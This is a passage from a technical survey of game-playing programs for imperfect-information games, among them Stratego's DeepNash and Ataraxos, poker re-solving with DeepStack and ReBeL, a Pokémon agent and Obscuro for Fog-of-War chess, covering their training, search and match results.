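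The first strong Stratego program therefore did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind system trained by self-play with R-NaD, the moving-magnet method. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), prematurely claimed that the game "has now been mastered". Most strong players had already left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents there did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

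### Three networks trained before play

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built, beat the best human player and does use search. Most of its computing still happens before play, when it trains three neural networks:

- The setup network fills the 40 starting squares one at a time. At each square it gives a probability for every type of piece, taking into account the pieces already placed.
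- The move network gives a probability for every legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw.
- The belief network predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces.

The setup and move networks learn together from the same self-play games. This matters because a player's beliefs depend on how opponents arrange their pieces. In a smaller test with a single training run, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with uniformly random ones, and the program improved much less. The random setups were weak, and training on them also gave the move network false assumptions about where opponents place their pieces.

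The move network receives the last 32 moves and a large set of hand-designed summaries instead of the full record of a game. The summaries include, for example, whether a piece has ever fled from a revealed Marshal or passed up a chance to attack one. These are useful clues because a Spy can defeat a Marshal by attacking it, so a piece that runs away from one is probably not a Spy.

In each round of training, 16 graphics processors each play 1,536 games in parallel for 202 moves, producing about 5 million positions. The move network trains only on moves with a large estimated advantage, positive or negative, which excludes at least three quarters of the data. This filter made each round about 2.5 times faster and helped the network learn more from the same number of simulated moves. Sokota and colleagues do not fully explain the second effect.

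The belief network trains afterwards, on games between the finished networks. The simulator records the true type of every hidden piece, which gives the correct answer for each position. The network predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, so it can learn, for example, not to predict a second Marshal. Training also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. This helps it handle unfamiliar positions, which human opponents often create and self-play would not.

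### Why update size and regularization shrink together

Like the other regularized policy gradient methods, Ataraxos pulls its policy towards a magnet during training. The magnet for the move network picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for that piece. Unlike R-NaD, Ataraxos keeps the magnet fixed and gradually weakens the pull. It reduces the size of its policy updates at the same time.

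The biased pennies game shows why the two should shrink together. Suppose each player's step also includes a pull of strength α towards a fair coin. (A penalty on squared distance stands in for the KL divergence here, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

x ← x + η(3y − 2) − ηα(x − ½), y ← y − η(3x − 2) − ηα(y − ½)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by (1 − ηα)² + 9η². Without the pull, the players spiral outwards, as before. With it, they spiral inwards as long as

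η < 2α / (9 + α²).

Any step size below 0.2 works when α = 1, but the limit falls to about 0.022 when α = 0.1. The weaker pull needed to settle near the true equilibrium therefore requires smaller steps. Starting with a strong pull and large steps, then reducing both, gives fast progress early and accuracy later.

No such formula exists for a network with 14.7 million parameters, and Sokota and colleagues describe what worked in practice. In round t, the weight on the move network's magnet is 0.05/t^0.3, which falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 rounds. The learning rate stays at its maximum for about 2,300 rounds, then falls to a twentieth of that by about round 35,000. PPO's clipping and a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that played the games also limit each update.

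Sokota and colleagues compare the regularization to an energy reserve. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program never reached its potential. In tests with three random seeds, removing either schedule materially affected playing strength, although the researchers did not retune the other settings to compensate.

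### One decision during play

Ataraxos takes its starting arrangement directly from the setup network. It then uses search for every move:

1. The belief network generates about 1,000/n possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, where n is the number of legal moves.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the program makes the move and lets the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves.
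3. It averages the move network's value estimates at the positions reached. This gives an estimated value q̂(m) for each legal move m, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).
4. It uses these values to update the move network's policy for this one decision.
5. It draws a move at random from the updated policy.

With 25 legal moves, for example, the program considers 40 arrangements and plays each out 25 times. The procedure takes about 1.26 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

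The update in step 4 is a step of magnetic mirror descent. It starts from the move network's policy π₀, with a weight of α = 0.002 on the penalty for moving away from the magnet ρ and β = 0.02 on the penalty for moving away from π₀. The new policy is

π(m) ∝ [exp(q̂(m)) · ρ(m)^α · π₀(m)^β]^(1/(α+β)).

Suppose a player has three movable pieces with one legal move each. The magnet then gives each move a probability of 1/3, so it doesn't change their relative weights.

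| Move | Move network's probability | Estimated value | Weight | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 59.2 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 78.3 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The weight for A is e^(0.10/0.022) × 0.60^(0.02/0.022), or about 94.2 × 0.629. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the last column. Move B's value is only 0.02 higher than A's, equivalent to one percentage point in the chance of winning, but its probability almost doubles. The program still plays A 43% of the time. Without the pull towards the move network (β = 0), B's probability would be over 99.99%, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to which arrangements the program happened to sample.

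The beliefs and values in this calculation assume that both sides play like Ataraxos. The search works out which pieces Ataraxos would probably have in those places and does not look for the actual opponent's habits.

### Update equivalence

The 2023 paper gives the reasoning behind this kind of search. It defines a planner as update-equivalent to a training algorithm if, at every information set, the planner plays each action with the same probability the algorithm would give it after one more round of training.

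Another full round of training would change the policy at every information set in the game. But in magnetic mirror descent, the new probabilities at an information set depend only on the old probabilities there and the values of the actions under the old policy. The program can therefore wait until it reaches an information set and compute the update only there. It plays the same strategy as if it had updated everywhere, without having to consider the other private situations it could have been in. This works only for training methods whose current strategy is worth playing, which rules out ordinary CFR, where only the average strategy over all rounds converges.

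Sokota and colleagues proved that the sampled update approaches the exact one as the number of playouts increases. Their basic version draws histories from the correct belief and plays every game to the end. Ataraxos approximates this with a learned belief and with value estimates after 40 moves.

The small step also helps with the problem of planning from a fixed belief, which gave a player in the pennies game no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to "always Heads". Heads and Tails have equal values at the equilibrium mixture, so an update that starts there changes the mixture only by pulling it toward the magnet. With a fair coin as the magnet and Ataraxos's settings, the update would move the probability of Heads from 0.667 to about 0.653.

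This does not guarantee that a step improves the strategy. For fully cooperative games, Sokota and colleagues proved that a small enough step of mirror descent, the version without a magnet, never lowers the expected score. For adversarial games, they rely on experiments in which magnetic mirror descent converged. Kubicek and colleagues note that the step size limits how much a single update can harm or help a strategy, and that exploitability can still rise in the worst case.

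The 2023 paper tested the adversarial version in Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, starting from a policy that moved at random and representing the belief with only ten particles. Exploitability is hard to estimate for a program that searches, so Sokota and colleagues trained a new opponent against it for 10 million steps and measured that opponent's results. On a scale from 0 to 100, search lowered the random policy's approximate exploitability from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. A policy trained with magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps scored 20 and 15 without any search. One update therefore helped a very weak policy considerably, but left it much more exploitable than a trained policy.

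The evidence on speed comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. In the usual two-player game with five-card hands, the new search method, based on mirror descent, scored 24.62 out of 25 at about 2 seconds per move. The best method based on public information had the same score but took 180 seconds per move. With seven-card hands, which hide more information, the new method scored 24.28 at 2 seconds per move, while the public-information method scored 24.18 at 310 seconds.

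### The matches

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 online games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. This margin was unusually large. Top players seldom win by much, because good play involves risks and a fair amount of randomization.

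The conditions gave Niemeijer a reasonable chance to find weaknesses in Ataraxos. The games took place over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that the program's strategy was fixed and would not adapt to him. He should therefore have been able to exploit any weakness repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

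The program also played 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship, winning 38 and losing 2. These opponents varied in strength, and each had much less opportunity to study the program.

Some of Ataraxos's habits surprised experienced players. It surrounded its Flag with Bombs only about two thirds of the time and often left it in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It put strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and its moves revealed less about its pieces' identities. It was also more willing to accept an early draw when it estimated that continuing would be a mistake, as in the eleventh game.

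Ataraxos's final training runs used 16 H100 processors for a week and 4 more for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate a cost of $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, based partly on how long the DeepNash paper's corresponding author recalled training took. Cheaper hardware and faster code account for only part of the saving, because Ataraxos needed about 160 million self-play games and DeepNash about 5.5 billion. The two programs have never played each other, and DeepMind turned down a proposed match because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

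### How much of the strength comes from search

Ataraxos used search throughout the match with Niemeijer, so that result doesn't show how strong the trained networks are without it. Sokota and colleagues measured this separately by playing different versions against a fixed reference opponent and converting the results to Elo ratings.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
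| Move network alone | 0.004 | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| 200 playouts of 10 moves | 0.26 | 2169 (2153–2186) |
| Full search, belief based on random play | 1.07 | 2148 (2108–2188) |
| Full search, no pull towards the magnet | 1.26 | 2174 (2138–2215) |
| Full search, no pull towards the move network | 1.26 | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Search adds about 123 Elo points, which under the usual formula corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the network alone, although Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in such a heavily randomized game. A much lighter search gives more than half of the improvement in a fifth of the time. The learned belief adds about 70 points compared with one that assumes random play, but search helps even with the latter. The magnet also seems to help, though the intervals overlap.

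The last row shows that taking a small step matters a great deal. When the update ignores the move network's probabilities, the program becomes far weaker than the network without search. The program's values estimate results against a copy of itself, so a policy based entirely on them overfits to that copy's peculiarities, which other opponents don't share.

Sokota and colleagues applied the same design to three other games. Barrage is a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces on each side. Dou dizhu, the card game in which VRPO had beaten PerfectDou, pits one landlord against two peasants.

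| Game and measure | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage: score against Niemeijer over 50 games | 55% | 67% |
| Hanabi, two players: perfect games | 70% | 78% |
| Hanabi, three players: perfect games | 78% | 90% |
| Hanabi, four players: perfect games | 69% | 88% |
| Hanabi, five players: perfect games | 27% | 58% |
| Dou dizhu: points per game against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

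In Barrage, the smaller game, the network beat three of the four top-ranked players without search, scoring 62% and 74% against two of them. Niemeijer played the version with search in his second series, after he had learned something of the program's style, so his results probably understate the gain from search. But each series had only 50 games, so the difference of 12 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

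The Hanabi results are much more reliable because each figure comes from 10,000 games. Search made the largest difference with five players, where the trained network was weakest, and results improved with each additional player who used search. In dou dizhu, Ataraxos with search beat its own network by 0.107 ± 0.012 points per game. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the two peasants. Against the network alone, search gained about 0.12 points for the peasants and 0.10 for the landlord, each with a standard error of almost 0.04, so this is only weak evidence that search helps the peasants more.

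Giving Ataraxos more time per move would eventually stop helping, because additional playouts only make its single update more accurate. Later methods go beyond a single update by continuing to train during the game.

### What the method needs and what nobody has measured

Nobody has computed Ataraxos's exploitability in Stratego. It beat strong human players in matches, including one who had three weeks to look for a flaw, but a person can try only a few ideas in 20 games, while a program trained to beat Ataraxos could try millions. Such a program would give a lower bound on exploitability, as trained opponents did in the small games. Training it against the full search would be slow, however, because ten million moves by Ataraxos would take about 146 days on a single H100.

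Training and search both depend on an exact simulator. Sokota and colleagues wrote their own, aiming for about 10 million board updates per second, and the main training run used 208 billion simulated moves. For search, the simulator must be able to start from any position the belief network proposes and apply the rules correctly. This is difficult because Stratego's rule against endless chasing depends on earlier positions. Sokota and colleagues expect the approach to be practical for other problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

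The method also requires a finite and fairly short list of moves. The search tries every legal move, and the updated policy assigns a probability to each. With a budget of 1,000 playouts, a player with 25 moves can test each against 40 arrangements of the hidden pieces, but a player with 500 moves could test each against only two. In dou dizhu, Ataraxos avoids a long list of moves by searching at each of the smaller choices that make up a play of cards.

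## Solving from a shared belief in poker and Pokémon

Ataraxos updates its policy only for the pieces it actually has. The programs that first beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em did far more computation during play, finding a new equilibrium for the rest of the hand that covered every pair of private cards either player might hold. This calculation needs a starting point that doesn't depend on either player's private information.

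### The public belief state

A public belief state combines everything both players have seen with a probability distribution over each player's private information. In hold'em, it consists of the cards on the table, the bets, and a probability for every hand each player might hold. Poker players call a distribution over hands a range.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary referee. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise, but only the referee may look at the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, 156 probabilities in all. The referee looks at the player's card and draws an action using the probabilities announced for that card. Suppose a player announces a 90% chance of raising with an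 ace and a 30% chance with any other card, and the referee then raises. Both players can calculate by Bayes' rule that the probability of an ace has risen from 1/13 to 1/5.

Nobody has private information in this version, so it resembles chess. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities. The game is strategically the same as the original, provided both players know each other's strategies.

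Without these probabilities, the rest of the game has no definite value, because what a bet reveals about a player's hand depends on how often that player bluffs. Once every hand has a probability, the subgame can start with hands dealt at random according to those probabilities and continue under the normal rules. In a two-player zero-sum game, the subgame then has a single value, just as a complete game does.

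The deal must include hands other than the one the program holds. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a player with two kings. If the search considered only that hand, it would compute the opponent's replies as if the opponent knew about the kings.

### One re-solving step

DeepStack was the first program to apply this kind of depth-limited search to poker with a theoretical guarantee. As Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) explain in *DeepStack*, it computes a fresh strategy at each of its turns and throws it away after acting. Between turns it remembers only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much that hand may earn. One step works like this:

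1. The program combines the public cards and bets with its own range and the opponent's limits. A gadget turns the limits into a range for the opponent.
2. It builds a tree of possible bets, usually up to the end of the current betting round.
3. It runs a round of CFR on this tree for all hands of both players. The current strategies imply a range for each player at every point where the tree stops.
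4. It gives these ranges to a neural network, which returns one value for each hand of each player. CFR treats the values as final payoffs.
5. After about 1,000 rounds of steps 3 and 4, it averages the later strategies, looks up the probabilities for its real cards and draws an action.
6. It updates its own range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's limits with the values it computed for the chosen action.

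When a new public card appears, the program removes the hands that contain it and uses the limits computed for that card. The program doesn't need to update anything after the opponent acts, because the next gadget computes a suitable range from the limits.

The network needs the ranges as input because a hand's value depends on how the players reached the position. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors where wins count double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every choice earns 0 on average. A search that looked one move ahead and used these zeros would rate every strategy as equally good, including "always rock". A network that receives the range can return −1 when the range is all rock, because the opponent will answer with paper.

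Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error stays below ε and each step uses T rounds of CFR, the exploitability of the complete strategy is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, because the program considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything. This reduced the tree to about 10 million decision points, which one consumer graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

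### Giving the opponent a way out

The opponent's range is the difficult part of the public belief. The simplest approach, unsafe solving, assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. An opponent who has played differently can exploit the resulting strategy, just as player 2 exploited "always Heads" in the pennies game.

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, solved this with what researchers now call the resolving gadget. Chance first deals the opponent a hand, with probabilities that depend on the deck and the program's own earlier play but not on the opponent's earlier choices. The opponent sees the hand and either stops for a fixed payoff or enters the subgame. The fixed payoff is what the opponent could have earned with that hand by playing a best response to the blueprint from then on.

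If the new strategy let any hand earn more than before, the opponent would enter with that hand and profit. The program can always prevent this by sticking to the blueprint, so no equilibrium of the gadget game allows it. The safety theorem follows: a player who uses the new strategy in the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else is no more exploitable than the blueprint. It requires that:

- the game is a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall;
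- the subgame contains every history consistent with the public information;
- the stopping payoffs are the opponent's true best-response values against the blueprint;
- the deal uses the correct probabilities for chance and for the program's own play;
- the program finds an exact equilibrium of the gadget game.

The proof works backwards from the start of the subgame. No hand is worth more to the opponent there than it was before re-solving, and nothing outside the subgame has changed, so no earlier decision can be worth more either. If the solutions are approximate, exploitability can rise by at most (n − 1)ε_S + ε_R. Here n is the number of opposing information sets at the start of the subgame, ε_S bounds how much the opponent could have gained at any of them by improving on the stored strategies, and ε_R is the new solution's exploitability in the gadget game. A program that re-solves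 repeatedly must take each new set of values from the strategy it has just computed rather than from the original blueprint.

In the pennies game, this protection also keeps player 1 from improving on the blueprint. Player 2 has covered a coin, and player 1's blueprint calls Heads half the time. The blueprint earns 1/2 if the coin shows Heads and 1 if it shows Tails, so player 2 can opt out of the subgame by giving player 1 these amounts. If player 2 enters and player 1 calls Heads with probability x, player 1 earns x against Heads or 2(1 − x) against Tails. Player 2 will therefore enter with Heads if x is below 1/2, and with Tails if x is above 1/2. Either change lowers player 1's payoff, so re-solving returns the same 50/50 strategy. This strategy is safe, but its exploitability is still 1/6.

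The equilibrium strategy, x = 2/3, would earn more against Heads but only 2/3 against Tails, down from 1. This change is worthwhile in the full game because player 2 has no reason to choose Tails against the blueprint. The gadget protects the payoff against each side of the coin separately, so it rules this strategy out.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) recovers some of these lost opportunities by taking the opponent's earlier mistakes into account. Against the 50/50 blueprint, player 2 loses 1/2 more by choosing Tails than by choosing Heads. Player 1 can safely give this gift back, which lowers the payoff that the new strategy must protect against Tails from 1 to 1/2. The improvements over the protected payoffs are then x − 1/2 for Heads and 2(1 − x) − 1/2 for Tails. The max-margin rule makes the smaller improvement as large as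 possible, which gives x = 2/3, the equilibrium. Without the gift, max-margin also stays at 50/50. In larger games, one mistake may lead to several subgames, and the program has to divide the gift among them so that it doesn't give back the same amount twice.

Burch and colleagues compared safe solving, which uses the gadget, with unsafe solving in Leduc hold'em. They started with an almost perfect equilibrium, deleted the strategy for the second betting round and reconstructed it. With the gadget, exploitability approached zero as the solver ran longer, while unsafe solving levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. They also tried to improve a cruder strategy with an exploitability of 0.382. After 2,000 CFR rounds, exploitability was between 0.23 and 0.29 with the gadget and 0.39 with unsafe solving. Unsafe solving scored very slightly better in direct matches against the original strategy.

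Another problem is that a gadget game can have many equilibria, some of which play badly. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a pennies game where player 1 can also forfeit, which is always a mistake. If the blueprint forfeits half the time, re-solving may leave it unchanged, because the opponent stops with either side of the coin and never tests what player 1 would do next. The remedy makes the opponent enter the subgame with every hand at least occasionally, in proportions taken from the blueprint. In tests on Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, this could cut exploitability by more than half. With the resolving gadget, it performed about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee.

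### From DeepStack to Student of Games

DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em within a few months of each other. Brown and colleagues' ReBeL later combined search with self-play training. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to chess, Go and the board game Scotland Yard. Poker results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

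| Program | Before play | During play | Key result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Trained value networks on about 11 million random poker situations | Re-solved at every decision to a limited depth | Won 486 ± 40 against 33 professionals |
| Libratus | Computed a blueprint and used it directly in the first half of each hand | Solved the second half to the end of the hand, in finer detail | Won 147 ± 39 against four top professionals |
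| ReBeL | Trained value and policy networks by self-play with search | Ran the same search as in training | Won 165 ± 69 against the top professional Dong Kim |
| Student of Games | Trained a value and policy network by self-play | Re-solved on a tree that grew towards likely lines of play | Beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best Scotland Yard program |

The poker margins aren't comparable across programs, because the opponents differed. The ranges are a 95% interval for DeepStack and one standard deviation for the other two. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable win rate. DeepStack's result used a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards. Of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack, ten lost by a significant margin. Only the top three could win prizes, so some of the others may not have played their best.

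DeepStack was also tested against local best response, an algorithm that can find weaknesses people might miss. The algorithm sees a program's action probabilities and picks the best immediate reply, assuming no further betting. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from older programs that had solved a simplified game in advance, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack, it lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand. DeepStack may still be exploitable, but finding its flaws would take a more elaborate search.

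Libratus had no value network to cut its search short, so every subgame it solved extended to the end of the hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that this took too much computation in the first half of the hand, so the program used a stored strategy there, called the blueprint. When an opponent chose a bet size that the blueprint didn't include, Brown and Sandholm's techniques let Libratus solve a new subgame containing that bet.

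ReBeL searched during training to learn which beliefs matter. After solving one subgame, it recorded the values as training data, picked a position at the edge of the tree and solved again from there. Brown and colleagues found that a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful in a shortened version of hold'em. DeepStack had trained successfully on random situations by using poker-specific features and carefully choosing which situations to generate.

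ReBeL also searches without a gadget. It stops CFR at a random iteration and plays as if both players were following that iteration's strategies. A single iteration may produce a poor strategy, even "always rock", but this does no harm if rock comes up 40% of the time overall and the opponent can't tell which iteration was picked. Schmid and colleagues note that the guarantee requires using the same search algorithm in play as in training. Student of Games keeps safe re-solving instead.

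### Simultaneous moves and hidden reserves

In poker, one player acts at a time and has only a few sensible bets, but in the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, both players act at once and each has hundreds of options. Each player has a team of six creatures, secretly selects four and starts with two on the field. Every turn, each player chooses moves or replacements for their two active creatures before seeing the other's choice. Once both have chosen, random damage and misses can lead to hundreds of different outcomes.

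*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) adapted Student of Games to this format. Its agent plays under open team sheets, which reveal each creature's moves, abilities and items but not how the player divided its stat points. Players also don't know which two creatures the opponent has in reserve.

The program treats every turn as a small game of simultaneous choices. It lists the possible sets of four creatures the opponent may have brought, at most 15 at the start and six once the first pair appears. Let b(w) be the probability of set w, and U_w(a₁, a₂) the average value after the program plays a₁ and the opponent plays a₂. The value of the turn is

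max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of Σ_w b(w) Σ σ₁(a₁) σ₂(a₂ | w) U_w(a₁, a₂),

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of actions. The program has one mixed strategy σ₁ because it doesn't know the opponent's reserves. The opponent, who does, has a separate strategy for each w. CFR solves the game with one set of regrets for the program and one for each possible set of opposing creatures. Neither player's strategy depends on the other's current choice, which is how the calculation represents simultaneous moves.

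Several simplifications keep this manageable:

- The program assumes that the opponent knows its own reserves and stat points. This makes its play cautious, and it can't plan to exploit the opponent's ignorance.
- Each opposing creature has about 10 million possible stat allocations, but the program considers only a handful of common ones. After each turn, it simulates the turn again under each candidate and gives more weight to those that reproduce the observed damage and order of moves.
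- Beyond the current turn, it considers only 16 combinations of actions per player, chosen mainly by its policy network. With six possible sets of creatures, that makes 16 × 16 × 6 = 1,536 values per turn.
- A custom simulator enumerates the random outcomes with their probabilities. The search keeps the eight likeliest at most, which covered about 97% of the probability in a test.

The program updates its belief about the reserves using the strategies from its last search. The next search draws from that belief without giving the opponent an option to stop, so the gadget's safety theorem doesn't apply.

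The program first learned to imitate 122,804 human games. It then played about 83,000 games against itself over 32 rounds, searching at every decision. The networks learned from the values the search computed and the results of the games. Yu used roughly 250 hours on L40S graphics processors for self-play and 15 on an A100 for training, two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the best-known poker and Stratego projects. Over the run, the search budget rose from 8 to 32 units, multiplied by the number of possible opposing sets. Each unit lets the search examine one further turn.

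On the public website Pokémon Showdown, the program won 89 of 150 best-of-three sets, or 59%, against opponents with an average rating of about 1320. Its own rating briefly reached 1492, inside the top 500, but usually stayed between 1350 and 1400. This is above average for the site but well short of the poker programs' level. The opponents did not know they were facing a program.

In half of those sets, the search took a median of 2.7 seconds per decision, and in the other half a larger search took a median of 23 seconds. The larger search had won 59.6% of games against the smaller one in testing, but on the website they won 60.0% and 58.7% of their sets, which is not a meaningful difference.

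Removing search made the program much weaker. A simple search that looked one turn ahead and counted material won 71% of its games against the policy networks playing alone. These networks had learned mainly to guide a search, so Yu also trained a separate policy with PPO for 256,000 self-play games. The imitation network, with search but no self-play training, beat this policy in 70% of games. Self-play training also made a large difference. With the same search, the imitation network won only 19.5% of its games against the final network.

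Computing an equilibrium made little difference against opponents that didn't adapt. Yu replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, a search method that lets each player favour promising actions without solving for an equilibrium, and the new version scored 51.7% against the original over 2,048 games. Computing an equilibrium mattered more against an opponent Yu built that could see the program's action probabilities and the true reserves. This opponent won 83.6% of its games against the UCT version's mixed strategy but only 49.6% against the CFR version's. When the CFR version always played its most likely action, the same opponent won 77.7%. The opponent selected its four creatures using the program's own method, so the test doesn't cover opponents that bring unexpected reserves.

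The main remaining weakness is that the value network is too optimistic early in the game. Eight more rounds of training produced no measurable gain in strength, although Yu thinks larger networks and more data might help. The shortlist is another limitation because it contained the human opponent's actual pair of actions on only 64% of the turns where Yu could check.

### The cost of covering every hand

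PokaiTrainer's belief about the reserves needs at most 15 probabilities. In Hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands before any public cards appear, so a belief about both players needs 2,652 probabilities, and there are about 1.6 million ways to deal both hands. Each public card rules out some hands, which reduces these numbers. DeepStack could therefore compute a strategy for every hand, although it grouped the hands into 1,000 clusters for its value networks.

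Stratego has at least 10³³ starting arrangements. A computer that processed a trillion probabilities per second would need over 30 trillion years to go through one player's range once, and CFR would have to do this hundreds of times for a single move. A faster solver wouldn't help much, because even the value network's input would be too large to store. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for ReBeL, whose network input grows in proportion to the number of private situations.

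One response is to group similar situations. Kubíček and Lisý's program LAMIR learns a simplified model of the game in which each player has only a fixed number of private situations at any point, then searches in that model. It handled positions where the public information was consistent with more than 10¹⁸ states, and won up to 80% of its games against policies trained with R-NaD. The tests covered only games without chance events. A guarantee for the simplified game doesn't carry over to the real one, because the search gives every situation in a group the same strategy. Other programs keep the real rules and search only some of the situations consistent with the public information, an approach that has worked in Fog-of-War chess.

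## Search without shared knowledge in Fog-of-War chess

Fog-of-War chess, also called dark chess, uses the pieces and moves of ordinary chess, but players see only the squares that their own pieces could move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, whose owner may not see the attacking piece. Players whose pawn cannot advance know that something is in front of it, but not what. In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king, but Stannat (2026) proved in *Fog of War Chess* that they can't guarantee a win in this game from every starting position, even if the player with the rook knows where the enemy king starts.

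*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player at Fog-of-War chess. It ran on a desktop computer and had no training in the game.

### Almost nothing is public

The poker programs start from a public belief state, which works because both players see the same table and bets. In Fog-of-War chess, the players see different squares, and neither knows exactly what the other can see. A search that relied only on shared knowledge would have to include all the positions player 1 considers possible, all those player 2 might consider possible in any of them, and so on without limit.

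These chains can connect positions with little in common. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions that can arise after two moves by each side. In one, White has brought out both knights. In the other, White has brought out only one, and Black's queen has crossed to White's side of the board. The shortest chain between them, found by computer search, has nine steps.

The number of positions can also be enormous. Suppose each side has pushed all eight pawns until they block each other, then shuffled its other pieces around its first three rows. Each side has about 2 billion possible arrangements, so a player who sees none of the enemy pieces faces at least that many positions. The shared set contains at least 4 × 10¹⁸, compared with 1.6 million in two-player hold'em. Real games rarely come close because players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, an average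 of 17,264 positions were consistent with what Obscuro had seen.

### Which positions the search keeps

Knowledge-limited subgame solving starts from the positions that one player considers possible and follows the chain only a step or so further. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) illustrates it with a number game. In a six-number version, chance draws a number from 1 to 6 and gives each player a different clue, such as "2 or 3" for player 1. The players then choose Heads or Tails, with payoffs that depend on the number.

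| Number | Player 1's clue | Player 2's clue | Player 1's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | Kept |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | Kept |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | Kept |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 | Kept |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | Dropped |
| 6 | 6 | 5 or 6 | Dropped |

Player 1 knows that the number isn't 1 or 4, but the search has to keep both. If the number is 3, player 2 thinks it may be 4, and will choose partly based on what player 1 would do if it were 4. If the search dropped 4, the computed opponent would reply as if it knew player 1's clue, as in the poker example with two kings. Player 1 also knows that player 2 has ruled out 5 and 6, so the search drops them. A search based on shared knowledge would keep all six numbers, because the clues overlap in a chain from 1 to 6.

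In the 2021 version, player 1 follows the blueprint at the boundary numbers, 1 and 4, and the search changes only what player 1 does with "2 or 3". Dropping 5 and 6 then loses nothing, because they affect the calculation only through player 1's play at "4 or 5", which is fixed.

Obscuro uses an unfrozen version, which re-optimises player 1's play at 1 and 4 as well. This gives the search more ways to improve the strategy, but dropping 5 now affects the result, because player 1 has to play the same way at 4 and 5 and the search chooses that play by considering only 4. If player 1 had the clue "4 or 5", the program would run a different search and might play differently.

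### Why the safety guarantee fails

A frozen search at one information set chosen in advance is safe, in the same sense as re-solving with a gadget in poker. Search can be unsafe when a program runs it at whichever information set it reaches. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a game in which chance draws a number, which doesn't affect the payoffs, and shows it only to player 1. The players then play matching pennies for one point, and player 2 wins if the coins match.

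If there are 100 numbers and the blueprint has player 1 play Heads 52% of the time with each one, player 2 can gain an average of 0.04 points by always playing Heads. Suppose player 1 draws 37 and searches. The strategy for the other 99 numbers stays fixed at 52% Heads, so player 1 plays Heads too often overall, and the best available correction is to always play Tails with 37. This lowers the overall frequency of Heads only slightly, to 51.48%.

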